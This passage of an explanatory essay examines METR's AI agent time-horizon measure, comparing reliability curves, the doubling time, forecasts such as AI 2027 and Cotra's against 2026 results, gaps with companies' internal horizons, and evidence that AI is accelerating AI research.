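S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. Every model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and the human contractors had about 0.37. People with the same 50% horizon as an agent would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. As models improved, k hardly changed, and nearly all the progress came from a lower failure rate throughout the task.

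Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a rival account without using a failure rate. It treats task length like a chess player's strength. In the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies chess ratings, a player of strength T beats one of strength t with probability T/(T + t). If the agent is the first player and the task is the second, this is METR's own curve with β equal to 1, and the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon. Hilton judged that this account explains the data about as well as Ord's half-life model.

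The choice of curve matters little in the middle but a lot at the ends. The table applies three curves to GPT-5 that all pass through its 50% horizon. The last two also match its 80% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | Success on an eight-hour task | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life (k = 1) | 44 minutes | 9% | 2 minutes |
| METR's logistic (β = 0.81) | 25 minutes | 26% | 29 seconds |
| Weibull (k = 0.67) | 25 minutes | 20% | 14 seconds |

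The last two curves differ by only a factor of two at 99% because they share two points. Ord reports that in fits to the full data, the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the logistic's, and that the data do not strongly favor either curve. He concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain, although much useful work needs that level of reliability.

### Falling failure rates, or mixed tasks?

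If tasks differ in difficulty, success can fall more slowly than a half-life predicts even when agents don't become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are harder, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other half are easier, with a half-life of eight hours. Average success is 73% on 30-minute tasks. A single constant failure rate would then predict 28% on two-hour tasks, but the mixture gives 45%, because nearly all the successes come from the easier tasks. The failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant on every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

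Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any curve of the form METR fits to its data, with β no greater than 1, could come either from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate or from tasks on which the failure rate rises. Measuring the curve more precisely would not distinguish the two cases.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate is constant, the agent's chance of succeeding twice on a task equals its chance of succeeding once on an equally demanding task twice as long. Zhao compared the two in METR's run records. For each of the five strongest models in the Time Horizon 1.0 data, double successes were more common than a constant rate would imply, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. That would fit agents whose early mistakes compound, and it is the opposite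 of Ord's revised view that the rate falls.

The evidence for a rising rate is fragile. In the Time Horizon 1.1 data, the result held for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the same way. It held for none of the ten when Zhao used every pair of runs but kept only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that a two-hour task resembles the first two hours of a longer one, and that tasks of different lengths have the same spread of difficulty. The data would look much the same if difficulty for an AI grew faster than human time. Settling the matter would take experiments in which agents attempt the same task at several lengths.

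Ord's original half-life model could therefore still hold for individual tasks, even though it fits the whole suite imperfectly. Which side of the dispute is right makes little difference to the doubling time, as long as the curve keeps its shape while T grows.

The comparison with Moore's law holds for that regular doubling and for its probable dependence on investment and competition. It fails on cost, and "twice the horizon" has no fixed meaning, unlike "twice the components". The comparison also gives no reason to expect decades of further growth. Moore's law lasted because an industry kept finding ways to make components smaller and cheaper. For agents, the corresponding question is how long developers can keep expanding computing power and the supply of tasks worth training on.

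## What the doubling implied for timelines, and how the forecasts fared

A common milestone in forecasts based on METR's trend is a 50% time horizon of one work month, or 167 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, so the horizon has to grow about 200-fold from there:

log₂(167 × 60 / 50) ≈ 7.6 doublings

The arrival date then depends on how long each doubling takes.

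| Doubling time | Projected horizon in November 2026 | Work month reached |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.8 hours | October 2032 |
| 7 months | 6.7 hours | mid-2029 |
| 4 months | 32 hours | September 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 48 hours | June 2027 |
| 3 months | 107 hours | January 2027 |

The middle column can already be checked against results. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon has doubled every 3.8 months on average since February 2025. It needs only about two more doublings to reach a work month. At the recent pace, agents would get there in mid-2027, and even if the doubling time immediately returned to seven months, they would get there in early 2028.

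Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that the paper's most important numbers were the slope of the trend and its forecast date of 2030 for agents to reach tasks one work month long. METR's public summary of the forecast circulates in two wordings, "under five years" and "under a decade". METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* uses the longer period, for agents that match human researchers on projects lasting months. The wordings are compatible, since 2030 is about five years after the paper, and even at one doubling a year, the slowest pace METR considered likely, agents would reach a work month in under eight years. On METR's own tasks, its central forecast now looks about two years too late.

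### AI 2027 and the shrinking doubling time

The best-known forecast built on the trend is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It assumes that task length grows superexponentially, and by 2027 its agents can do tasks that would take people years.

Two common arguments support expecting superexponential growth. AI Digest suggests that going from one-week to two-week tasks may require more new skills than going from one-year to two-year tasks. Better AI may also speed up the development of its successors. Kwa adds that an AI able to do anything a person can would have no upper limit on its time horizon, so growth would have to become superexponential at some point.

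The difficulty is that a small change in the assumption moves the dates by years. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

D · (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

months. When r is below 1, this total can never exceed D / (1 − r), so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. With D at 3.6 months and r at 0.9, that date is three years away. Ten doublings from a work week would bring the horizon to about 20 working years. They take 23 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, 36 months if the pace is constant and 57 months if each is 10% longer. Kwa reports that in the AI Futures Project's own model, this one parameter can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to set it with.

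Early progress was slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August 2025, a reader replying to tdo pointed out that the superexponential line on the scenario's chart reached four hours at 80% reliability by the end of the year. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes at that reliability, more than three doublings short. Another reader noted that the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real bug fixes, was 75%, while the scenario's figure for the end of that month was 85%.

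The scenario did better at predicting how much AI would speed up AI progress. METR found in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged this several months ahead of *AI 2027* in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The scenario was too fast on task length in 2025 but apparently too slow on this speedup, which mattered most to its story. The AI Futures Project has since revised its dates, and its recent updates still project an early takeoff.

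### Forecasts against results

Forecasts that extended the seven-month trend have been too slow. AI Digest, for example, predicted that agents would do tasks of one work day in 2027, one work week in 2028 and one work month in 2029. In its March 2026 update, the same page reported agents doing coding tasks of more than 14 hours, so the first forecast had already come true.

Cotra made a more careful forecast on 14 January 2026. She extended the long-run trend from Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon, which gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the pace might have picked up, she raised her median to 24 hours. Seven weeks later she withdrew the forecast as much too low. METR's suite then had 19 software tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once, four of them reliably. Cotra's new guess was more than 100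 hours by December.

| Forecast | Predicted 50% horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest | 8 hours in 2027 | passed in early 2026 |
| AI Digest | 40 hours in 2028 | about reached by November 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 (middle 60% of her range: 15 to 40) | about 40 hours in November |
| Cotra, March 2026 | over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | about 40 hours in November |

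Cotra's January median was too low, and her March guess was probably too high. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the recent pace. Her March revision relied on the very uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6, which she had declined to take literally. Projecting the four-month doubling time from February 2025 and ignoring every later model would have given 32 hours, which is closer than either of her forecasts.

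Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful for much longer. Short tasks are hard to divide, but a team can split up a month-long project and often benefits from doing so. Most projects that take many months may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the individual tasks.

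She thinks this probably won't work completely, because it might take two months just to split a six-month project into parts that people can do without understanding the whole. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by how long a large team would need. Kwa sees a related problem in that METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no conversation with a person, whereas months-long human work usually involves collaboration. A "three-year horizon" could mean replacing an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or replacing one who works entirely alone, and it isn't possible to tell which from METR's data.

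### Benchmark hours and working hours

All of these dates are for METR's tasks. Ordinary jobs often require more reliability and background knowledge, so a forecast for them needs a correction. Suppose, for illustration, that the correction is a factor of 50. That is 5.6 doublings, or about 40 months at the original pace, which would move the date for a work month of dependable work from mid-2029 to late 2032. At 3.6 months per doubling, the delay would be 20 months and the date would be early 2029.

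Reliability alone could account for a factor of 50. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Under METR's curve with β equal to 1, an agent reaches 98% only on tasks at most 1/49 as long as its 50% horizon. This is a rough guide at best, because METR has far too few tasks to measure success rates that high.

Kwa's note gives other reasons not to treat a model's horizon as a measure of which jobs it can do. Horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success. Kwa could not explain this, since price ought to track the hours involved. He also warns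 that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work automated. An agent that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes a person longer.

The way METR scores tasks may matter more than their length. The original paper found that agents succeeded less often on mildly messy tasks but that the trend was no slower, though METR scored those tasks automatically too. In August 2025 METR tried a stricter standard on 18 tasks from open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but METR staff reviewed the code as a whole and found none of it ready to use as it stood. Tests and documentation were often missing, which matters to maintainers but doesn't affect an automatic score.

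Kwa doubts that better benchmark design can fully remove this gap. To build gradable tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities, METR would have to make them more realistic than the tasks AI companies use for training, which is hard.

The TH2 update of November 2026 therefore included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's summary of *MIT Technology Review*, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. According to Faisal's article, no model cleared the bar. Both findings in the summary can be true if a design can be nearly acceptable and still not worth running. Either way, the models had improved in a year but were not yet doing the job. They were also worse than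 people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so there is no doubling time for judgment to compare with the one for software.

Other tests gave similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real work from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. METR (2026) had tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported in June that the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But the model occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

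### What OpenAI's own work shows

The most direct evidence on working hours comes from inside the AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction is an important qualification, because Fortune (2026) reported from the same data that more than half of the successful tasks on which agents spent four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

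A second installment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed on 18 November. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference systems, the software that runs finished models.

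Three days later the technology writer Ramez Naam used these figures to attack the whole family of forecasts. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared the companies' internal 80% horizons with those implied by METR's trend. For the same models, the implied horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, he put the implied 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

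The 26.7 hours is Naam's estimate, not a METR measurement. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, into METR horizons. The estimate looks high because METR's 80% horizons have usually been about a quarter to a fifth of its 50% horizons, so a model with a 50% horizon of one work week should have an 80% horizon of roughly 8 to 10 hours. Using that range would cut the ratio for OpenAI from 133 to between 40 and 50, which is still a very large gap.

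Naam's critics objected that ECI may be the wrong index to convert from, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he used, and that some internal tasks may be impossible. The last objection could have a large effect. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, perhaps because the request is confused or the data is missing. An agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With β equal to 1, its 80% horizon falls from a quarter of its 50% horizon to a sixteenth. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation fairly well. They show an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, so success falls very slowly as tasks get longer.

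Missing context could explain much of the rest. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code, and OpenAI's researchers know their own code. If OpenAI measures task length by its researchers' pace, that difference and the fourfold effect of impossible tasks would together shorten horizons by a factor of 20 to 72. That would explain Naam's gap, and METR's measurements could be right for METR's tasks. The shorter horizon would still apply to an employer, because real work includes confused requests and experienced colleagues.

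Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening. A constant gap would only delay the forecast dates, and a factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace. If internal horizons are growing more slowly than METR's, the delay keeps increasing and the extrapolation doesn't reliably predict what agents can do at work. Naam found much slower growth at OpenAI between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implies. But four months is little more than one doubling time, and employees tend to give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. The claim is plausible but needs at least another year of data.

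### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to expect a shorter doubling time is that AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Kwa warned that nobody can calculate this effect from time horizons alone, because it depends on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. METR looked at research speed more directly in two studies from November 2026.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People using Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up from changing the model. The study was a pilot on a single task with an unusually clear measure of success.

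The larger study was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary, it estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment about the cause of the speed-up, which matters more for forecasting than the study's other findings.

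Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates what the estimate would require. Progress comes from both more computing power and better methods, so doubling the overall pace through methods alone would mean finding improvements perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so labor would have to increase 4- to 9-fold. Cotra rounds this up to about 10-fold because the easy discoveries would run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12-fold, which is close, but people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

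In her naive extrapolation, faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, leading to superintelligence within a year. This depends on the gains compounding faster than new ideas become harder to find. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

The public time horizons do not show this acceleration yet. Twice the pace of 2024 and 2025 would mean a doubling time of about two months, but METR's November figure was 3.6 months. This may be because the assessment of Anthropic included internal models that METR's public chart leaves out. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit steady progress with one jump, at Claude Mythos. If the public models move to a two-month doubling time, agents' time horizon will grow from a work week to a work month by about the end of March 2027.
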